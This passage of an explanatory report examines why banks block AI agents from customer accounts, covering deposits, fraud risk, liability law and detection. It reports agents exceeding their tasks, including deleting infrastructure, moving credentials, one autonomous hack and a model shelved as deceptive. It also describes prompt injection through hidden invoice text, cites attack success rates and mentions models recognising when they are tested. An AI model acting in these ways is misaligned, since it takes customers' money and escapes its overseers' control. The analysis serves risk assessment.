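Similar rules can restrict Canadians more, because they may have fewer permitted routes. Scotiabank is a partial exception, since it promised only to limit agents while it monitors concerns. In this respect, it is closer to Bank of America than to the other Canadian banks.

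### Deposits as a reason

US banks have told regulators that agents might move customers' idle cash out of their accounts in search of higher interest, according to 财联社. This concern does not appear in the Canadian banks' reported statements. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent a year. The average US chequing account pays 0.1 percent.

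A large shift of this kind would be expensive for the banks. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and 财联社 estimates that paying 3 percent on them would cost about $47 billion a year. Slok also worries that losing many of these cheap deposits would affect lending as well as profits, because banks use them to make loans.

This gives the banks a commercial reason to block agents, but it doesn't show that their security reasons are false. A bank that feared either fraud or losing deposits would refuse to let an outside agent transfer money. It could still allow read access, but that would protect deposits less well, because an agent that can see a large balance earning almost nothing can tell the customer to move it, which takes a few minutes.

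US regulators have privately welcomed the blocks, 财联社 reports. They also think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorizes an autonomous agent to make transactions, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Canadian banks presumably also want to keep low-cost deposits, and the press has described RBC's ban partly as a contest with AI companies over who manages customers' money. But the evidence that banks raised the issue of deposits with regulators comes from the United States.

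### TD and BMO in both countries

TD and BMO operate in both Canada and the US, so comparing their rules in the two countries could show whether either bank is stricter in Canada.

TD's US bank announced on 20 October that it was working with Akoya, a data network, to help financial apps and data providers connect to TD through secure APIs, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Taps Akoya to Power Secure Open Banking API Access* (2026). By 29 October, it was public that TD was refusing direct logins by agents in Canada.

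The two measures are compatible because TD's Canadian customers can already connect approved apps through an API. The Akoya arrangement suggests the same preference for APIs over shared passwords in the United States.

The arrangement concerns financial apps and data providers in general, so it doesn't show that TD has opened its US accounts to AI agents. An agent might receive TD data through such an app, but the reported announcement doesn't mention agents or any access that would let them make payments.

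It is also unclear what TD does in the United States when an agent tries to log in with a password. Sunil, Mon Guide Finance and 송 each name US banks that restrict agents or hold customers responsible for what agents do, but none mentions TD or BMO. TD may refuse such logins there too without having announced it, or its US rules may differ.

BMO provides even less to compare, as it has not published a separate US rule on agents. Its spokesperson's statement on 28 October referred to the bank's digital properties without limiting them to Canada, so it could cover BMO's US online banking, but he was answering a question from the Canadian press. A US customer who wants to use Muse would have to ask the bank whether it is allowed.

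## What can go wrong, and what evidence is there that it has?

Banks in both countries gave security as a reason for blocking outside agents, and RBC also cited agents that act beyond a client's expectations. These concerns cover four problems. An agent can misread a request or do more than the customer asked. A fraudster can redirect an agent by planting text that it will read. A thief can steal the passwords that the agent's maker stores. A criminal can log in with a program that the bank mistakes for a customer's agent.

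AI companies have tested how often their models overstep or obey planted instructions, and have published the failure rates. Evidence from real bank accounts is much weaker. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that agents were operating inside US customers' accounts, but it didn't give the number of cases or mention any losses.

### Agents that misread or exceed a request

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a credit card bill with a balance of $1,380 and a minimum payment of $45. The customer means the balance, but the agent misreads the request, as a new human assistant might, and pays the minimum. The customer then owes interest on the rest.

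An agent can exceed a request by pursuing the right goal through steps the customer never approved. For example, if a payment fails because of a daily limit, the agent might raise the limit or draw on a line of credit. Developers want agents to be persistent because one that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but that persistence can also lead an agent to do more than the customer wanted.

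Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes a harmless case from programming. He asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, why a stray scrollbar had appeared in his software, told it to look through the code the software depends on, and walked away. A few minutes later he saw it open a browser window and go to the faulty part of the program, although he hadn't told it to use a browser.

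In a more serious case in Australia, a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, which led to the country's first known autonomous AI hack, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents overstep, drawing on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

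The 48 percent figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol without the extra safeguards used when a model is available to the public. Ordinary bill payments are also easier than the tasks in this test. The closest banking equivalent of those tasks is a payment the bank has declined, where the agent can either tell the customer or look for a way around the refusal.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra always stays within its task. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of the model, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also advised reading the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test might behave differently in a real account.

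GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions more often than the earlier GPT-5.5, according to NeuralTrust, a security company that summarized OpenAI's results. These actions included deleting infrastructure and moving credentials.

In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

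OpenAI caught this problem before release. But a bank that admitted an agent because it tested well would need it retested whenever its maker changed the underlying model, and the bank might not know about the change.

### Planted text that redirects an agent

Prompt injection means planting text that an agent takes as an instruction. It works because the user's request and the material the agent reads both reach the AI model as text, and the model can mistake one for the other.

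Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay the invoices in her email. One email is from a fraudster and contains instructions to send the payment to a different account. If the agent follows these instructions, it sends her money to the fraudster from a session she opened herself, so the bank sees a correct login and an ordinary payment.

People fall for fake invoices too, but a fraudster can also put text in an email that an agent reads and a person can't see, so the customer may not notice anything wrong even if she checks the email. The fraudster needs an agent that both reads material from outsiders and can move money. Muse meets both conditions if a customer connects it to email and has it log in to the bank.

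Malicious instructions planted in material a model reads, such as emails, web pages or files, work more often than a user's direct attempts to make the model break its rules. In OpenAI's August 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks by an automated attacker. Planted instructions succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

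The setting also makes a large difference. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat summarized. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. On a graphical system, where the model uses windows and buttons, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. An agent that clicks through a bank's website is more like the graphical system.

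If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 86 percent. The lower rate after 200 attempts suggests that some tasks were easy to attack, while attacks on others almost always failed.

Later Claude models resisted prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that resistance to prompt injection improved most in coding, computer use and browser use.

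| Model | Setting | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical system | Off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical system | Off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical system | On | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Planted text, several settings | Unclear | Average success rate | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
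| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | Unclear | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan test | Unclear | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan test | Unclear | 15 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | Unclear | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | Probably on | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Only the Gray Swan rows allow a direct comparison between models. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, so it probably reflects that software's protections as well as the model. The table has no results for Muse.

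The difficulty of the attacks matters too. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Such an attacker is harder to withstand than a fixed list of attacks, which developers can prepare for.

Even a perfect score in 129 scenarios leaves some uncertainty. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a model that fails 2.3 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all. Real attackers also repeat whatever works rather than choosing at random. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, The Decoder reports. But Anthropic has since released newer models that may resist attacks better, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as the world's most powerful model.

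The laboratory tests mainly measure whether an agent follows planted instructions, so none of these percentages is the chance that a customer loses money. A customer loses money this way only if the agent also encounters such instructions while it has access to the account, and neither the customer nor the bank stops the payment.

For example, if one task in 10,000 exposed an agent to planted text and 3.77 percent of those attacks worked, about one task in 265,000 would go wrong before any approval step or fraud check. The one-in-10,000 rate is hypothetical. The real rate is unclear, and it would rise if criminals found such attacks profitable.

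### Stolen passwords and sessions

If an agent company stores many customers' banking passwords, a thief who breaks into the storage can steal them all at once. The thief can then log in as each customer without having to trick the AI model. A one-time code sent to the customer's phone may stop a thief who has only the password. But a thief who steals data from an open session can sometimes continue that session, because the website treats the data as proof that the customer has already logged in.

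JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, called it insecure for agents to move money through credential-sharing services, according to EconoTimes.

In their reported statements, neither Mills nor the banks described a theft of banking passwords from Muse or another agent company. The nearest parallel is in business software, where AIToolly (2026) describes an attack through a customer-service platform that compromised 700 organizations. The attackers used legitimate access and no malware.

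Attackers commonly log in with stolen credentials. AIToolly cites a 2025 report by the security company CrowdStrike in which 81 percent of "interactive" intrusions, those that an attacker carries out by hand, used legitimate credentials instead of malware. Banks face the same problem because a thief who enters the correct password looks like the customer.

Some agents also rely on add-ons from strangers. OpenClaw users, for example, can install "skills" from an online marketplace. The Biggish's *OpenClaw skills marketplace exposes credentials in 283 apps* reports that one skill contained instructions for agents to collect credit card details for purchases, which sent the card data to the AI model's provider. The security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, or 12 percent, were malicious.

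These figures show that people's credentials were at risk, but not how many people installed the skills or lost money. They are also weak evidence about the risk from Muse, which keeps passwords in Meta's own secure storage. A breach of that storage could be larger, though, because Meta would hold many more people's passwords. The banks would also have trouble limiting the damage, since they have no list of the customers who gave Muse a password.

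### Criminals' programs that pass as agents

A criminal who has a customer's password can use a program to log in. Until recently, a bank could treat a login from a data centre, followed by very fast clicks, as a sign of fraud. If many customers start using agents, the same pattern will often be innocent. The bank then has to turn away more genuine customers or let in more criminals.

Faulkner, an industry executive, writes in Digital Transactions that the banks their company works with "cannot reliably distinguish" a customer from an agent acting for one. Fraud-detection models are trained on years of human behaviour, so they may flag legitimate agents and approve criminal ones. A bank executive told Mills that it is similarly difficult to tell whether a customer authorized an agent or the agent gained access by itself.

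HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, found one case of what it called potential abuse. Somebody working through an AI agent added credit cards in quick succession and repeatedly attempted payments. This resembled the early stage of carding, in which criminals test which stolen card numbers still work. A single suspected case doesn't show how common this is.

A criminal may also use a genuine agent instead of imitating one. HUMAN Security explains in another article that checking whether traffic comes from a known agent is not enough. The check can confirm which company's software is connecting, but not whether the account holder is giving it instructions.

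The largest criminal campaign in the October coverage was a different kind of attack. Hong cites a September 2026 research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on three open-source AI agents that allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organizations. They took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of those organizations. In the note, the Alliance warns companies that this capability is "already commoditized and in active use against the retail sector".

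The campaign shows that criminals can use agents to steal on a large scale. It doesn't show a customer's agent making a mistake, or a criminal's program posing as a customer's agent to a bank. Blocking Muse from online banking would not have prevented the campaign, because the attackers broke into organizations' systems rather than using customers' logins to get into bank accounts. Banks still have to deal with the consequences when criminals use the stolen cards.

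AI companies train their models to refuse this kind of work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. But a criminal can choose another model, or use open-source software and remove the restrictions that a company would enforce on its own service.

### What Axios reported about bank accounts

In the 22 October report, Mills called the agents "unauthorized", meaning that they broke the banks' rules. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, so it was not a break-in, but most banks require customers to log in themselves.

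People familiar with the matter told Mills that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills gave no example of a payment that a customer had not wanted. Bank executives called the situation horrifying, but their reported fears were mostly about what agents might do with access to money.

It is also hard to know whether these agents exceeded their instructions. Mills writes that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. A bank can see an agent's clicks, but not the customer's instructions. An agent that phones a call centre may be acting on its own or at the customer's request.

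Mills relied on unnamed sources for the detections. EconoTimes reported the same day that Reuters could not immediately verify them. It also noted that Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as banks responding to the risk, but did not say that each had confirmed an incident.

Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents, but that term might not cover an agent that a customer let in and that followed instructions.

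TVB USA reported that the Canadian banks did not answer when CBC asked whether they had seen similar activity. Their silence is weak evidence either way. A bank that had found nothing might want to reassure its customers, but banks also often decline to discuss security.

Schwab has publicly described repeated login attempts by agents, so the central claim that customers send agents to their accounts is plausible even without Reuters' confirmation. But Schwab blocked those attempts, so they don't show what agents do once logged in or whether they cause losses.

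There is more evidence of problems with agents that companies run themselves. About two thirds of organizations had a cybersecurity incident related to AI agents in the past year, according to a Cloud Security Alliance survey described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. The damage included data exposure, disruption and financial losses.

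BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations* summarizes another survey by the Alliance, which the AI security company Zenity commissioned. In that survey, 47 percent of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent, and 53 percent said agents had exceeded their permitted scope. The difference between two thirds and 47 percent suggests that the answer depends heavily on whom the researchers ask and what they count as an incident.

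In November, some US banks were also tightening controls on their own AI agents to stop them from escaping safeguards, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). This makes banks' concern about outside agents more credible, because they worry even about software they control. But a company's agent may work across many internal systems, while a customer's agent logs in to one person's accounts, so the survey percentages cannot be applied to Muse.

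### How a rare mistake adds up

A customer and a bank can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same error rate. Suppose an agent makes one wrong payment in every 1,000, a rate invented for illustration.

A customer whose agent makes ten payments a month would reach 1,000 payments in a little over eight years. One mistake in that time might seem acceptable in exchange for never having to pay a bill by hand, especially if the mistake is small and the bank can reverse it.

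If a bank's customers had their agents make a million payments, 1,000 would be wrong. If every affected customer complained, staff would have 1,000 disputes to handle. In each, they would have to find out what the customer had asked the agent to do, and the bank usually has no record of that. There would also be the question of who repays the money.

The average also doesn't show whether many mistakes happen at once. People's typing errors are mostly unrelated to each other, but thousands of customers may use the same agent, and a faulty update could make it misread a payment page for all of them on the same morning.

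The size of each mistake also matters. A single transfer of somebody's life savings to a fraudster could do more harm than a thousand payments that are each a few dollars short. A bank might therefore accept a higher error rate for paying familiar bills than for adding a new payee.

### People make mistakes too

Customers already make mistakes without AI. They mistype account numbers, pay the same bill twice and fall for scams. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, up 25 percent from the year before, including $5.7 billion to investment scams, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

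An agent might prevent some of these losses. It doesn't panic when a caller claims the account is in danger, and it could check whether a new payee matches an earlier invoice. But it may not help a customer who already believes the scammer and tells the agent to pay. Fraudsters can also use planted text to deceive the agent itself.

The objection is a good one because the 1,000 disputes in the example may not be extra. Agents would add none if the same customers would have made 1,000 wrong payments by hand, but would double the number if those customers would have made only 500.

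Neither the fraud figures nor the laboratory percentages can show which is closer to the truth. The fraud figures give total losses in dollars, not the share of payments that went wrong, and they leave out honest mistakes. The laboratory percentages come from tasks that researchers designed to make the model fail.

A fair comparison would count wrong payments per 1,000 for agents and for people doing the same kinds of tasks, such as paying a familiar bill or adding a payee. It would record how much money each error involved and how much the customer got back. It would also have to separate mistakes from fraud, and payments the customer approved from those the agent made alone.

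The customers being compared would also have to be similar. People who try Muse early may be better with technology than the average bank client, which would make agents look safer than they would be for clients in general. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning volunteers to pay their bills with or without an agent.

Such a study would need many payments because errors are rare. If people got one payment in 1,000 wrong and agents got two wrong, researchers would need about 23,500 payments from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

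In their reported reasons for blocking agents, the banks did not cite any comparison of agents' payments with those customers made themselves. A bank that cannot tell agents from customers would also struggle to make this comparison from its own records, because it wouldn't know which payments agents had made. Schwab and Robinhood are better placed because they let clients connect AI models openly, so they can compare the resulting complaints with those from clients who trade by hand.

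## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money wrongly?

When a thief steals a password and empties an account, the customer can say that somebody else made the payment without permission. A customer who gave the password to an agent has a weaker claim, because the login was valid and the customer had authorized the agent to do some task. The dispute is over whether the payment went beyond that task, which the bank usually can't tell from its own records.

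In Canada, the bank's contract with the customer mostly determines who bears the loss. The United States has a federal law on this, but Congress passed it in 1978, long before software could log in with a customer's password and choose what to pay.

### RBC's agreement and guarantee

RBC says the version of its Electronic Access Agreement that preceded the ban took effect on 6 November 2023. Under that version, clients authorize RBC to accept any instruction that arrives under their sign-in credentials, and they are responsible for it as if they had signed it on paper. This includes instructions only "purported to be given by you", so RBC doesn't have to show that the client personally gave them.

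The agreement also contains the Digital Banking Security Guarantee, in which RBC promises to repay losses from unauthorized transactions in three situations:

- The transaction happened after the client told RBC that somebody might know the credentials, or that there was suspicious activity.
- The client can show that fraud, theft, trickery or force was involved, reports it immediately and cooperates with the investigation.
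- RBC, its employees or its service providers were negligent.

The exclusions that follow apply "despite the above". RBC does not repay clients who share their credentials, break any other obligation in the agreement, or contribute to a transaction "in any way". The first example of contributing is voluntarily disclosing credentials to someone else. As written, the exclusions let RBC refuse to pay even if the sharing did not cause the loss.

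Suppose a client tells RBC on Monday that she gave Muse her password, and money disappears on Tuesday. She reported the problem before the loss, but she had also shared the password. If the exclusion for shared passwords still applies, RBC's promise to repay losses after a report covers only passwords that leaked without the client's help. Reporting is still worthwhile because RBC can then lock the account.

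RBC's one exception to its password secrecy rule lets clients give their password to an aggregator or to a service that verifies accounts. Muse probably doesn't qualify when it pays bills, because RBC describes aggregation as collecting and presenting account information. If Muse did qualify, sharing the password with it wouldn't break the client's agreement, but RBC says it is not responsible for losses that result from the sharing.

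Outside the guarantee, RBC accepts liability only if it was negligent by reasonable commercial standards. It accepts no liability for a third party's actions, even if RBC was negligent, and Meta would be a third party.

### The changes of 1 November

RBC changed the agreement five days after it announced the ban. Its *2026 Updates To The Electronic Access Agreement* (2026) lists amended wording on unauthorized transactions and new definitions of "losses" and "non-waiver", but no rule on AI agents. RBC says it wanted consistent language within the guarantee. One inconsistency was that the version on RBC's security page also promised to repay losses from technical failures in the bank's systems.

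The summary doesn't give the new wording, so it's unclear whether clients are now more or less likely to recover a loss. The changes were probably not a response to Muse, because RBC has to give at least 30 days' notice of an amendment. It therefore had to give notice by 2 October, more than two weeks before its chief executive first publicly raised the idea of a ban. RBC had also changed its deposit account agreement on 3 August, including the sections on payment instructions and liability for damages, according to its *Notice of Change* (2026).

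Clients accept the new Electronic Access Agreement by signing in to online banking on or after 1 November. If an agent got past the block and signed in before the client did, RBC could presumably argue that the client had accepted the agreement.

CIBC's *Electronic Access Agreement* has a similar effect. A customer can be liable when somebody else uses the customer's card or user ID "without your authority", if the customer contributed to that use. Voluntarily disclosing a password may count as contributing. CIBC could therefore agree that an agent had no authority to make a payment and still refuse to reimburse the customer. The loss can exceed the account balance if the account has overdraft protection.

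BMO customers agree to be responsible for all instructions that come with their login details, and the bank may accept those instructions "without any further verification". A separate liability section contains exceptions.

### What Canadian law adds

No nationwide law or regulation limits a Canadian's loss from an unauthorized transaction in a bank account, according to HillNotes' *Online Banking Fraud* (2025), a briefing from the Library of Parliament. However, the Bank Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, unless the holder was grossly negligent in protecting the card or its security details.

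The main protection for bank accounts is the Canadian Code of Practice for Consumer Debit Card Services, a voluntary code from 1992, last revised in 2004. The Canadian Bankers Association has committed its members to applying it to online transactions. Under clause 5(3), customers are not liable for losses beyond their control. These include losses from unauthorized use to which they "unintentionally contributed", as long as they cooperate with the investigation.

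A customer could argue that this describes an agent's mistake, because she contributed to it unintentionally. The bank would answer that she gave away the password on purpose. The code was not written with AI agents in mind, and banks have put some or all of it into their contracts, so the dispute again depends on the contract's wording.

Quebec went further in November 2024, when its legislature passed Bill 72, which limits consumers' liability for unauthorized use of a deposit account in a similar way to credit cards. But the limits take effect only when the government sets a date, and it had not done so when HillNotes published its briefing in October 2025. If they are in force and follow the credit card rule closely, the dispute would be about whether a customer who gave an agent their password, against the bank's warnings, committed a gross fault.

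A customer who disagrees with a bank's refusal can go to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments. In 2023, about one in five of its fraud cases ended in a settlement or a recommendation to compensate the customer. The ombudsman says it has no legal basis for going beyond the contract, so a clear exclusion for shared passwords would be hard to overcome. According to an expert analysis in Law360 Canada, customers must often prove that the bank made an error, a high bar for vulnerable victims.

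The consumer group Option consommateurs has called for uniform rules that would shift more of these losses to banks. The Canadian Bankers Association opposes a cap on customers' liability, arguing that people would then have less reason to prevent and report fraud.

### Regulation E in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover electronic payments from US consumers' accounts. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If the bank and the consumer disagree, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized, whereas a client who relies on RBC's guarantee has to show fraud.

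Under US Regulation E, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss bears at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. The consumer's liability is unlimited for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized one, if an earlier report would have prevented them. Under the regulation's official commentary, carelessness such as writing the PIN on the card doesn't raise these limits. RBC, by contrast, doesn't cover clients who keep a poorly disguised note of their credentials near their device.

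Regulation E has an exception for a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the means of access, such as a card or password. If a consumer gives his brother his debit card to withdraw $50 and the brother takes $500, the consumer bears the whole loss. He also bears the loss from his brother's later withdrawals until he tells the bank that his brother may no longer use the account. The exception doesn't apply if the other person obtained the card or password from the consumer by fraud or robbery.

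When the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, published *Agentic AI Payments* in January 2026, US federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on how liability rules apply to AI agents. The association asks whether a customer who authorizes an agent has given it an access device, and what happens if somebody compromises the agent. It leaves both questions open but warns that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Banks would benefit from that reading, though the association presents it as a gap in consumer protection.

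Lande (2026), a bank lawyer, warns of the opposite outcome in *New Reg E Liability*, that banks may end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' errors. Lande asks whether an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets has in effect stolen the card. The answer may depend on whether the customer benefited from the purchase, or whether a false promise about what the agent would do led the customer to give it the card number.

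Regulation E refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. If the agent is a tool, the customer initiated the transfer. If Meta counts as the person who used the password, the customer gave it to Meta. The bank doesn't have to pay under either reading. To recover the money, the customer has to show that someone else, such as a fraudster, initiated the transfer.

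The banks' new contracts can't alone determine who bears the loss, because Congress barred agreements that waive a consumer's rights under the Act. Bank of America told customers in an October email that if they share their credentials, they are "responsible for activity resulting from that access". Keverenge (2026) points out in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* that this warning does not override federal protection against unauthorized transfers.

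Under Citi's terms, even a hacker who gets a customer's password from an agent counts as authorized. That term probably conflicts with Regulation E too, because the customer gave the password to the agent's maker, not to the hacker.

### An agent told to pay $400 sends $4,000

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a roofer $400, and the agent sends $4,000. The agent logged in with the customer's password, and the bank's block did not detect it. The dispute is over the extra $3,600.

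At RBC, the client probably bears the loss. The payment was made with her credentials, so she is responsible for it, and RBC's guarantee excludes shared credentials. She also told the agent to pay the roofer, and RBC excludes transactions that a client gives instructions for. Her best arguments rest on the debit card code's wording on unintentional contribution and, if she lives in Quebec and the new limits are in force, on provincial law.

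A US customer probably bears the loss too, for the same reason as the man who lent his brother a debit card. The agent had permission to pay the roofer and exceeded that permission. Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer, even if it was authorized. But the bank sent exactly the amount the agent instructed, so it would say it made no error.

The customer can still ask the roofer to return the money. A business that receives $3,600 by mistake usually has to give it back, and an honest one will. The loss then lasts a few days or weeks, which can cause trouble if rent is due in the meantime.

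### Planted text makes an agent pay a stranger

Suppose the agent reads a fake invoice with hidden instructions (a prompt injection) and sends $4,000 to a stranger. The customer wanted to pay her bills, but she didn't want to pay this invoice, and the money is probably gone by the time she notices.

The RBC client has a better argument than before because she is a victim of fraud, which the guarantee covers. But she also shared her password, and the exclusion takes precedence. She could point to the debit card code, under which a customer has not voluntarily disclosed a PIN that a criminal obtained by trickery. RBC would reply that nobody tricked her into giving Meta the password, and that the fraudster tricked the agent afterwards. She probably bears this loss as well, unless Quebec's limits apply or RBC repays her as a gesture of goodwill.

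The outcome under US law is uncertain. The bank would say the agent initiated the transfer with a password the customer furnished, so the exception applies. The customer would say the fraudster initiated it. She never gave the fraudster a password and got nothing from the payment. She could compare the agent to a malware-infected computer that sends money without its owner's knowledge, since that is a classic case of an unauthorized transfer.

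The malware comparison is good but inexact, because malware works against the user from the start, whereas this agent misjudged what it read while doing a job she gave it. If she reports the payment promptly and wins, she loses at most $50 and the bank bears at least $3,950.

| Case | Canada (RBC) | United States | Unsettled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends $4,000 instead of $400 | Probably the client, under the exclusion for shared credentials | Probably the customer, under the exception for furnished access | Whether the code's clause 5(3) covers an agent's mistake; whether an AI agent fits the wording of Regulation E | RBC; HillNotes; Consumer Bankers Association; Lande |
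| Planted text makes the agent pay a stranger | Probably the client, despite the guarantee against fraud | Could be either | Whether Quebec's limits apply; whether the fraudster or the agent initiated the transfer | RBC; HillNotes; Consumer Bankers Association |

The payment method can change who bears the loss. If the agent had paid by card, the customer could dispute the charge through the card network, and the networks promise that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorized transactions. Whether the payment was unauthorized would still be debatable, because under US credit card law a charge isn't unauthorized if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents seeking lower costs may send payments through newer systems, such as stablecoins, where customers might have less protection.

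### What the agent's maker accepts

A customer whose bank refuses to pay might turn to the company that made the agent. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer on a $20-a-month plan could recover at most $240 of the $3,600 overpayment, unless local law overrides the limit.

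It is unclear whether Meta accepts any more responsibility for Muse. Muse's record of its actions would help a customer prove that she asked for a payment of $400, but it would also prove to RBC that she had shared her password.

A customer can also sue without relying on the provider's terms, for example by arguing that the agent was a defective product. Attendees at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in late 2025 doubted that many customers would sue over small losses. Legal fees could exceed the sum at stake, and most online services use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions. Attendees also suggested that a company could break US rules against unfair and deceptive practices by misleading customers about what its agent does. A regulator could enforce those rules without customers having to sue.

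Representative Sam Liccardo wrote in a post on 27 October that Congress must "determine who is liable when agents exceed their authority". The post appears in LampLighter (2026), *Bank of America*, on the Drudge Retort news site.

### Does liability explain the bans?

RBC's memo and Schwab's chief executive raised liability as a concern. The direct cost of repaying clients is a weak explanation for RBC's ban, because the bank's agreement already leaves most of these losses with the client.

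But the contract may protect RBC less than it appears to. Quebec's limits could override it. A client could also accuse RBC of negligence if the bank detected an agent, let it continue and then approved an unusual payment to a new payee. If RBC openly allowed agents that log in with clients' passwords, it would have trouble using password sharing as a reason to refuse repayment.

Disputes cost a bank money even when it wins. The Consumer Bankers Association expects many customers to ask their bank for help and compensation when an agent makes a mistake, whoever is legally responsible. Fraud already made up 38 percent of banking complaints to the Canadian ombudsman in 2024.

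Liability explains more in the United States, where banks must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized and cannot remove customers' rights by contract. PYMNTS found that the large US banks draw the line between seeing an account and moving money, as a bank would if it mainly feared having to repay wrong payments.

RBC's ban also covers agents that log in only to read a balance, and such an agent cannot cause a wrong payment unless it does more than the client asked. RBC mentioned liability when it explained the ban to staff, but not when it explained it to customers. That omission doesn't prove much, since a bank has little reason to tell customers that it worries about having to repay them.

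If Meta promised to repay every wrong payment Muse made, RBC would have much less reason to worry about liability. But clients' passwords would still be on Meta's machines, and RBC still could not limit what an agent did after logging in.

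## How can a bank detect an agent, or admit one safely?

RBC can enforce its ban only if it can distinguish agents from clients. Both enter the same password, so the bank has to judge from how a visitor connects and behaves. It could also offer a separate connection where agents identify themselves and receive limited access, as Schwab is trying with its MCP server.

### What gives an agent away

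Websites have had to recognize automated visitors for years. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites an estimate that bots produced 51 percent of web traffic in 2024. An AI agent uses a real browser to do what people do, so it lacks many of the signs that older detectors look for.

A bank can first check where a login comes from. Muse's logins come from a data centre, but this is weak evidence of an agent, because a customer using a virtual private network may also seem to connect from one. The bank also knows which devices a customer normally uses, and an unfamiliar device makes a login more suspicious.

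Browsers give websites technical details too, such as the operating system, screen size, time zone and installed fonts. Together these form a browser fingerprint. If a customer in Halifax has always used an iPhone, a login from a Linux computer set to another time zone stands out.

A bank can also look at behaviour. People type unevenly, scroll smoothly and move the pointer across the page to a button, while agents often fill a whole field at once, scroll in jumps and click without moving the pointer first. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds two more signals: the timing of the traffic and details of how the software sets up its connection.

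An agent on the customer's own device is harder to recognize. It may be a browser extension, such as Claude for Chrome, or a browser with an agent built in, such as OpenAI's Atlas. Its login comes from the customer's home network and a laptop the bank already trusts. The customer may even log in personally and then hand over to the agent, so nothing about the login is unusual. The bank can then recognize the agent only by its behaviour during the session, and has to do so before the agent does anything important.

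RBC's ban covers both kinds of agent, but the bank can probably enforce it much better against Muse than against an extension on a client's laptop.

### How accurate is detection?

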